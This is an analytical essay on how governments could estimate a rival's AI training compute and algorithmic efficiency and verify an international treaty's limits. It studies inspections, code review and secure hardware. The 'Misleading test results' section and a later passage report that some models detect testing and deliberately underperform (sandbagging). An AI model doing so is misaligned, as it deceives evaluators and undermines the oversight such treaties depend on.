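If algorithmic progress is slow, compute is the larger unknown for the first year, but efficiency is the larger one by the second. Slow progress has this effect only if it is well established. An analyst who suspects that the rate is 1.6-fold but can't rule out 10-fold still has a wide range of estimates.

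A very recent test has a similar effect. If efficiency improves 10-fold a year, then with the wide range it becomes the larger unknown once the last tested model is more than about four months old. Developers of open-weight models release often enough that an analyst might sometimes have test results for a model newer than that.

The last row matters most in practice. Once the 90% error in compute exceeds a factor of about 8, compute is the larger unknown even after a year without a test. Cottier and Bye estimated the number of chips at Huawei's Horinger campus to within about a factor of 2, but they didn't have to estimate how much of the site went into one model, or for how long. Epoch AI allows for a factor of 10 when analysts must fill a serious gap in the inputs, and a hidden cluster could easily leave such a gap. Efficiency is therefore the largest unknown for a rival with visible data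 centres and an old tested model, but not necessarily for one that hides its chips.

The assumption of independent errors can fail too. A rival short of chips has more reason to look for savings, so low compute may coincide with high efficiency. The two errors would then partly offset each other, and the true range would be narrower. A rival with plenty of chips can run more experiments to find savings, which would widen the range.

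### Models that nobody outside can test

Every estimate so far starts from a model that the rival has released, but the rival decides when to release one, so an estimate can quickly go out of date. For more than seven months in 2026, for example, Google released no proprietary model above its smaller Flash class. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) then reported that the new model scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis index, 23 points above Google's previous large model. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 41, so an analyst who kept testing the small models would have seen almost half of the improvement.

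A long silence is therefore hard to interpret. Google was quiet while it had a strong model coming, but a developer may also go quiet because it lacks chips, as Moonshot expected to do if it lost its overseas computing. Power use at the rival's data centres can help distinguish the two cases, because a busy site with no releases is more worrying than an idle one.

Counting from a model's release date also understates how old outsiders' information is. GPT-4 was released 218 days after its training ended, so at 10-fold growth a year, counting from its release would miss a factor of about 4. The period of unseen progress should run from when the developer settled the old recipe to when it settled the new one. Outsiders rarely know either date, so adding half a year to the time since release is sensible for a developer that tests its models for a long time before releasing them.

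If a state programme never releases anything, the analyst has to use the country's companies as a stand-in, although the programme could be better or worse than they are. A government can order companies to share their methods, then combine the best of each and add its own data, but strong researchers may prefer a company that pays well and lets them publish. No published data show which effect is larger. The company figures can still serve as the central estimate, but the ceiling should allow for differences between developers as well as between one developer's models.

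### Misleading test results

Tests can also make a model look weaker or stronger than it is. Some models detect that they are being tested and deliberately perform worse, which is usually called sandbagging. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. A rival could train a model to sandbag or, more simply, release a weaker version and withhold the better one.

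Small errors in measured capability become large errors in estimated efficiency. With k at 0.168, if 0.1 units of a model's capability stay hidden from testers, its compute efficiency appears to be about half its true value. If 0.3 units stay hidden, about what better methods add to the best models in a year, the error is 6-fold. Testers can do more with an open-weight model than with one they reach through a website, because they can train it further on the kind of task it seems to fail. A sudden recovery after very little training suggests that the ability was already there.

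Tuning a model for benchmarks makes its developer look more efficient than it is. If tuning explained all of the 0.12-unit difference that Ho, Denain and colleagues found between tests with and without published scores, it would double the developer's apparent efficiency. This error is most serious for the lower bound, which should be the safest part of the estimate, so that bound should be based on private tests where possible.

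A model's scores can also show that it is stronger in some fields than in others. The same researchers compared models' actual scores with the scores predicted from a single capability figure. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test that uses images. The researchers treat this as weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates on code. A rival's model with a similar imbalance could be much more capable in one field than its overall effective compute suggests, so a government worried about hacking would need a separate estimate of the model's hacking ability.

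### New paradigms

Extrapolating progress assumes that the next year will resemble the last few. Ho, Denain and colleagues tested this by fitting a straight line to the best models up to September 2024 and extending it by a year. The forecast was slightly too low, probably because developers adopted reasoning models that year. They had chosen the starting date to make the forecast look as bad as possible, so the small error is encouraging.

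But that test was about the best model in the world, and many companies adopted reasoning within months. A rival that secretly found such a method would gain an advantage over everyone else. Early reasoning models brought a 10-fold gain on some tests. A secret gain of that size, on top of ordinary progress, would raise the illustration's estimate from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP, which is outside the 80% range but just under the ceiling.

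The lognormal curve gives only about a 4% chance of effective compute above 10²⁸. If the analyst also sees a one-in-ten chance that the rival has made a secret step of this kind, that figure roughly doubles, to 9%, while the central estimate hardly changes. An analyst who worries about breakthroughs should therefore state the chance of one separately instead of widening the whole range to cover it.

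Outsiders can look for changes in how fast public models improve. In simulations, Ho, Denain and colleagues could detect a doubling in the speed of progress within two or three months, but their method also falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations that contained none. On real data, they found that the yearly gain rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units in April 2024, several months before the first reasoning model. This 1.95-fold acceleration was just short of their threshold of 2. Because the method needs a steady supply of test scores, it could detect a new idea spreading through the industry, but not one that stays inside a closed programme.

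### AI that speeds up research

Algorithmic progress could also speed up if AI systems do more of the research. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that this might speed up efficiency gains sooner than hardware gains, because developers can use a better training algorithm in their very next run, and finding one is mostly intellectual work, which AI may be able to do relatively early.

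The evidence from Google is mixed. Google DeepMind's October 2026 report found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", and also found that AI is automating some components of the work while humans remain involved. But on 29 November the *Financial Times* published an interview with Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind. According to *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026), he called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that help build their successors, a major factor in the quality of the Gemini 4 models and the speed of their release.

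These statements conflict less than they seem to. Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, and the report covers only Argon, the earliest. AI can also help a company release models faster by shortening debugging or the tuning of settings, without speeding up the whole path from idea to finished model. The report assessed that whole path. An executive in a newspaper interview has less reason to be precise and some reason to impress investors. The report is the better evidence for the period it covers, but it may already be out of date.

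How much an acceleration changes an outside estimate depends on how long it has lasted. If AI doubled the pace of progress for a year, a 10-fold gain would become 100-fold, and the central estimate in the illustration would rise to 10²⁸ FLOP. If the pace had doubled only in the last six weeks, the estimate would rise by about 30%. An analyst who watches the leading companies for signs of acceleration therefore has some time to adjust the estimate.

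A rival with weaker models and fewer chips would probably accelerate later than the leaders, because AI systems that do research need chips to run on and more chips for their experiments. The leaders' acceleration would therefore warn the analyst that the rival's might follow, though the rival's researchers could use foreign models for some of the work. If the leading companies kept their acceleration secret, the analyst would lose this warning unless the government could see what was happening inside them.

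Researchers also disagree about whether the acceleration would feed on itself. In Epoch AI's newsletter, Ho describes the usual model, which is based on how much efficiency improves when cumulative research effort doubles. If efficiency more than doubles, AI researchers improve the methods enough to keep speeding up their own progress. Published estimates fall both above and below that threshold. Most assume that efficiency has improved threefold a year, and Ho notes that assuming tenfold would make runaway acceleration more likely. He thinks that gains that depend on larger training runs make it less likely, because research effort alone can't produce them.

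Forethought disagrees about how much such bottlenecks matter. It argues in its newsletter that even if they made every step take 50% longer, each step could still be shorter than the one before. But it accepts that AI systems might be worse at improving their own discoveries than ours, because today's systems have learned from a large body of human writing about transformers, and no such literature would exist for a technique they had just invented.

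Ho is sceptical of a runaway, but still gives roughly a 15% chance to a 100,000-fold gain in a single year once AI has automated the research. A gain that large would invalidate any extrapolation from a rival's last tested model. Until then, the estimate needs to state its assumption that AI has not yet sped up the rival's research by much.

### Theoretical limits on efficiency

If progress could accelerate that much, a theoretical limit on algorithmic efficiency would be valuable. Most proposed limits start from the human brain. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates very roughly that language models need 100,000 times as much computation to learn as people do by adulthood, and suggests that the true limit is probably far beyond the brain's efficiency.

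Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates how much more efficient AI training could become. It puts a human lifetime of learning at 10²⁴ FLOP and assumes that training GPT-6, then a future model, would take 10²⁹. If each operation in the model were as useful as one in the brain, its training would be 100,000 times (five powers of ten) less efficient than human learning. The essay then argues that the brain itself is far from the limit, because people spend little of their lives in focused study, they must communicate through language, and evolution searches blindly. It takes its estimate of this further gap, another 4 to 10 powers of ten, from Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* The total is 9 to 15 powers of ten, with a midpoint of 12.

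Forethought calls this a rough note, and its first step depends on a forecast of compute. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used about 1,500 times less compute than 10²⁹ operations. Starting from that estimate instead, with the same assumption about how useful each operation is, would lower the total by about three orders of magnitude.

*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses a much lower limit of 100,000 times the efficiency of 2025's methods, and calls it highly speculative. One of its arguments is that efficiency has improved about 10,000-fold since 2014, so another 10,000-fold improvement seems more likely than not. This argument extrapolates from past growth and doesn't show that anything would stop progress at the limit.

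At 10-fold a year, developers would reach GATE's limit in about five years and Forethought's in about twelve. Both limits are too high to help an analyst estimate what a rival has trained in the past year or two. Even GATE's is about 800 times the ceiling in the illustration.

The brain shows that far more efficient learning is possible, but that alone is no reason to think a particular rival has found out how to do it. *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* discusses Ajeya Cotra's guess that computers would need about 1,000 times as much computation as a brain to learn the same things. She reasoned partly that today's neural networks need far more data than a person sees in a lifetime. The essay objects that a brain-like algorithm would be a different method, which nobody yet understands, so the amount of data current networks need is little guide to what it would need. It also points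 out that people can't use an algorithm that doesn't exist yet.

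## What an agreement could verify about methods

Under an agreement, inspectors could examine training code, datasets and unreleased models, which satellites cannot photograph. An agreement would also make algorithmic efficiency more important, because any fixed limit on compute allows better models as methods improve.

### How a fixed limit loosens

Suppose two states ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and both comply. If efficiency improves threefold a year, then after two years a run at the limit produces a model that would have taken 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP with the methods in use at signing. If efficiency improves 20-fold a year, the run produces a model that would have taken 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP with those methods, which is 400 times the limit.

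The limit would have to fall by the same factor to stay as strict as it was. The maximum size of a cluster exempt from inspection, which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets at 16 Nvidia H100 chips, would have to fall by that factor too. The table shows the situation after two years.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Effective compute of a run at 10²⁴ FLOP | Limit that would offset the gain | Exempt cluster that would offset it |
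|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP | 1.8 H100s |
| 10× | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | 0.16 H100s |
| 20× | 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP | 0.04 H100s |

At threefold a year, the exemption would shrink to a single H100 in two and a half years, and at 20-fold, in 11 months. According to MIRI's *Summary* of its verification research, most ordinary processors and gaming chips are too weak to need monitoring for now, but states will eventually have to change what counts as AI compute as algorithms improve.

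The faster rates probably overstate what would happen under a working agreement, because developers would not have increasingly strong models to distil and could not use methods that help only in very large runs. But better data and post-training could keep improving models below the limit, so a threefold gain each year remains plausible if research continues.

### How the draft treaty responds

The current draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires monitoring of those above 10²² FLOP. It also bans more than 10²³ FLOP of further training on any model that exists when the treaty takes effect. Scher and colleagues added this third limit because developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and anyone can download many of them.

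The proposed agreement would limit capability directly if anyone could confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. Because nobody can, it limits training compute instead. The limit is 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what DeepSeek used for its V3 model, which leaves a buffer for better methods. If efficiency improves threefold a year, that buffer will last about a year. The limit was also based on the methods of mid-2025. If efficiency has improved threefold a year since August 2025, the same limit already allows about four times as much effective compute. If it has improved 20-fold a year, the limit allows more than 50 times as much.

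The draft therefore lets the treaty's technical body revise its thresholds. The head of that body can change them immediately if waiting would pose a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless an Executive Council approves it. The council, which initially consists of the United States and China, decides by consensus, so either country could restore the old thresholds by withholding approval. Full review conferences take place only every three years. In that time, methods would improve 27-fold at a rate of threefold a year, or 8,000-fold at a rate of 20-fold a year, so the technical body would have to make nearly all the adjustments.

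To adjust the limits sensibly, the technical body needs to know how fast methods are improving. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would provide some of that evidence. Before such a run, the developer must submit all its training code and data and a compute estimate. American and Chinese inspectors at the site check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list, and both must then approve the run in writing. The technical body can request copies of the model during training, test the finished model and order a pause if the results look worrying.

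Inspectors would know how much compute went into these models and could measure their capability, so they could calculate efficiency far more accurately than outsiders. But the developers would be using approved techniques, so the tests would mostly detect improvements in data and in how developers combine those techniques. Scher and colleagues expect this monitoring to keep the technical body only "somewhat" up to date.

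The draft also aims to slow the improvement itself by restricting research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. The restrictions extend to research into better AI chips and training methods that would work outside monitored facilities. The technical body decides which of this research to ban and which to allow under monitoring. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, remains unrestricted.

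Scher estimates that a ban backed by criminal penalties would cut effort on frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. If the logarithm of efficiency grew at a rate proportional to effort, a cut to 10% would mean that a threefold gain took ten years instead of one. The real slowdown might be smaller, because competing researchers duplicate much of each other's work and AI systems could do some of the research instead.

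### What inspectors could learn about a recipe

Scher's June 2026 catalogue describes 28 mechanisms for verifying compliance with restrictions on AI research. Eight concern covert projects, twelve concern organisations that have declared themselves to inspectors, and five concern declared chips. The remaining three are meant to stop dangerous models and methods from spreading. Scher asks whether a country is complying, but several of the mechanisms would also show how efficient its methods are.

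The most direct way to verify methods is to review training code. For every run on monitored chips, inspectors or their software would check whether the code contains a new method that matters for frontier AI. Scher considers this especially valuable because the monitored chips would include those in all the largest data centres. He also proposes that AI systems screen all the code, experiment logs and research documents at high-risk organisations and report only possible violations. Inspectors would then need assurance that the right review happens every time and that the reviewing AI is competent and trustworthy.

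Training code shows a model's architecture, optimiser and training schedule. With full access to the code, an inspector could train small models with the same recipe and measure the recipe's gain over a reference method. A report that only flags a method as new doesn't show how large the gain is. Even full access to the code wouldn't show the quality of the data, and small tests can't settle how the gain changes in larger runs.

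Reviewing the training data would fill part of that gap, which could be large if most of the efficiency gain comes from data. Inspectors could see how much text came from other models, and so how much of a rival's efficiency depends on access to a stronger model. But techniques for proving that a developer trained a model on a particular dataset still need research, and "better data" is hard to define in a treaty. Scher suggests simpler rules, such as a cap on AI-generated text or a list of models that may generate it. Inspectors could check compliance without knowing how much compute the data saves, which they could learn only by training models on it.

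Auditors who work full-time inside a developer could learn things that appear in neither code nor data, such as which experiments failed, which methods the staff have stopped using and what the next model will contain. They could also find out when the developer settled on a recipe, which outside analysts usually have to guess. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and the draft treaty would place American and Chinese auditors in selected organisations. Scher regards record-keeping, with documents available on request, as easier for developers to accept but weaker as evidence. Either arrangement covers only the organisations that inspectors know about.

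Inspectors could interview researchers wherever they work. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff at a facility, and Scher suggests that a researcher's home country could oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. An interview could show whether someone had worked on a restricted topic and roughly what the work achieved. It would rarely produce a reliable efficiency figure, because large developers divide the work among many people and few know the whole recipe.

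The number of people to interview is manageable. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to frontier development. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate for everyone relevant. Interviews would become less useful if AI systems took over most of the research, because fewer people would know what a project had found.

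Whistleblowers can reveal a project that inspectors have never heard of. Scher expects them, together with ordinary intelligence work, to be the most effective way to detect covert projects. His model is the American programme that pays people who report financial fraud 10–30% of the resulting penalties. It has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The draft treaty also offers asylum to whistleblowers and their families. One person with documents could reveal more about a secret training method than years of satellite images. However, inspectors can't count on such a disclosure, and a lack of reports is only weak evidence that no covert project exists.

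Testing models for unexplained gains comes closest to measuring efficiency itself. If an agreement holds compute and methods roughly constant, a new model that does much better than expected suggests that one of them has changed.

Small gains would be hard to detect. On the capability scale of Ho, Denain and colleagues, doubling efficiency raises a model's score by only about 0.12 units, a difference that could be due to chance. If a doubling were the smallest gain a test could reliably detect, inspectors would need about eight months to notice efficiency growing threefold a year, and about three months if it were growing 20-fold a year.

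A test also can't identify the source of a gain, which might be a new algorithm, better data, a stronger teacher model or more compute than the developer declared. Scher adds that researchers still have no good way to predict capability from the inputs to training, and that models increasingly detect when they are being tested. He therefore treats a surprising score as a reason to investigate. Inspectors also need access to the model, so they can't use tests to measure the efficiency of a wholly secret project.

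Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start almost immediately, while most ways of monitoring what chips are doing need research first. Scher is uncertain how well countries could verify research restrictions overall, and considers data centres that inspectors don't know about the hardest problem. The mechanisms that reveal most about efficiency all require a known developer to inspect.

### Access that gives the recipe away

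Access that reassures one state about another can also help it compete with that state. Daley traces this problem to the nuclear test-ban talks of early 1963, when the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Inspectors might have been able to tell an underground test from an earthquake when seismographs could not, but they might also have spied. The treaty of that year did not cover underground tests.

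Daley borrows a comparison between missile silos and fermenters from the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. Silos are large, fixed and hard to mistake for anything else, so a rival can count them from a distance. A fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and may stand in a factory full of unrelated commercial secrets. Data centres lie somewhere between the two, because the buildings are visible but the same chips may serve a company, an army and an intelligence agency.

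Training methods are harder to inspect safely than data centres. An inspector can confirm that a run used less than 10²⁴ FLOP while learning little about how the developer trained the model. But an inspector who understands the training recipe well enough to judge the run's efficiency from it can probably copy it. If one state's methods are five times as efficient as the other's, a single thorough inspection meant to contain algorithmic progress could instead make the other state's permitted runs five times as efficient.

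The state with the better methods has more to lose from this exchange. Daley notes that a state that expects a lasting advantage has little reason to accept monitoring. He thinks an agreement is most plausible when neither side expects a small lead to last.

The draft treaty gives secret training methods limited protection. It requires access to code and data to be logged and bars inspectors from removing storage devices, but the technical body must share everything it learns with the United States and China. This may be tolerable during a long halt, because developers could use only approved techniques in monitored runs. A secret method would then lose much of its value, though it would regain that value if the treaty collapsed. In the agreement that Daley considers, states declare their large runs but continue development, so a good method keeps its full value.

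Daley also expects the conflict to reinforce itself. A state that fears what others might infer from its data will share less of it, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Politicians in the other state can then use that doubt to demand more access. Even a series of summary reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. He proposes that any monitoring system be "filterable", so that the inspected state can check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. In his view, it is still conjecture whether anyone can build such a system for frontier compute when the other state is hostile.

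### Checking a claim without seeing the method

Several proposals would let computers do the inspecting, so that people learn only the result. The fullest, in *Verification for International AI Governance* by Harack, Trager and colleagues, centres on a neutral data centre that both states build, inspect and guard together.

While a model trains, the developer's hardware produces cryptographic commitments, which are short strings that tie the developer to particular code, data and model parameters without revealing them. The developer later sends the encrypted files to the neutral data centre. Computers there confirm that the files match the commitments, run tests on them and release only the results. The inspecting state can supply tests that the developer never sees.

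The commitments could come from security features already present in some leading AI chips, which would allow a fairly quick start. They could also come from new devices that record the traffic between chips. These devices are much simpler than AI chips, so the two states could build them together and check that they do nothing else. Harack and colleagues think focused work might get such hardware built and installed in as little as several months, but they leave open how difficult and expensive this would be at full scale. They judge that rules about computation in data centres can't be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort.

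A centre like this could in principle check a claim about efficiency, such as a developer's claim that its recipe is at most twice as efficient as a public one. The centre could compare small models trained with each recipe, as Meta did to measure its own gain, and report only whether the claim holds. The test would need little hardware, since Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s can complete a run of 10²² FLOP in about a week. But some gains grow with scale, so a recipe that passed at 10²² FLOP might be well over the stated limit at 10²⁴. Testing at that size would take two years on the same chips or require a much larger centre.

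Protected tests of finished models are closer to being ready. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a version in which the model runs inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a chip that accepts only code both sides have approved. This hides the model's parameters from the tester and the test questions from the developer. The chip also computes a digital fingerprint of the model, which inspectors can compare with the fingerprint of the model that the developer trained or deployed.

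In November 2024, the report estimated that this method of proving two models identical would take one to four years to develop. Nvidia's version for the H100 worked on only one chip at a time at that point. In March 2026, MIRI expected only minimal versions soon and warned that existing chips might not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state. In the meantime, inspectors could sit beside the developer's staff during tests, but this would expose more of the developer's secrets.

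Secure hardware would not improve the tests themselves. Testers often need to train a model further or examine its internals to find out what it can really do, and this is hard to arrange inside a sealed environment. The 2024 report suggests doing this work in a mutually trusted data centre, or giving it to an AI system that both states had built for the purpose. MIRI judges that capabilities are still improving faster than people's ability to test them. Daley points out that research on minimal disclosure has so far covered only six narrow verification tasks.

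### Lowering the limit, limiting research or testing models

The simplest response to better methods is to lower the compute limit on a fixed schedule. Inspectors would only need to count operations, so developers could keep their methods secret. A schedule agreed in advance would also spare the two states a new argument each time methods improved.

But whoever sets the schedule has to assume a rate of progress. If they assume threefold a year and the true rate is tenfold, the limit will be about 11 times too loose after two years. If the two rates are reversed, the limit will be about 11 times too strict and will ban work that poses no danger. Even a correct schedule would eventually extend monitoring to consumer computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could do this and don't think anyone should.

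Limiting research addresses algorithmic progress directly, so the compute limit could stay in place for longer. It is also the most intrusive response, because it makes some scientific work a crime and requires someone to decide which ideas are too dangerous to study. Scher warns that governments could misuse the inspections for political repression, surveillance or the suppression of legitimate research. Verification would also be difficult, since about half of the innovations Barnett studied needed no more than eight H100s.

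Capability tests address what governments fear, regardless of the compute, algorithms and data that produced it, and protected tests could keep the developer's methods secret. The main drawback of testing finished models is that the results come late. Daley argues that detecting a dangerous model after someone has trained and copied it provides information but no warning. Testing copies of a model during training, as the draft treaty allows, would give some warning. However, no current test can establish the upper limit of what a model can do.

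The right mixture depends on what the agreement is for. If the aim is early warning between rivals who continue to develop AI, a compute threshold that inspectors adjust using test results is probably enough. If tests showed that efficiency had doubled, the states would halve the threshold. This approach would use a measured rate of progress instead of a guessed one and expose few secrets, but it would account only for methods used in models that inspectors can test.

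A halt meant to last for decades needs more than that. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, lowering the compute limit stops being practical within about three years, and tests can reveal progress but not prevent it. Some restriction on research is then hard to avoid, and Scher and colleagues are right to treat it as a drawback that comes with a long halt. Whether states would accept such restrictions depends partly on how far the protected methods of inspection can be developed before states need them.
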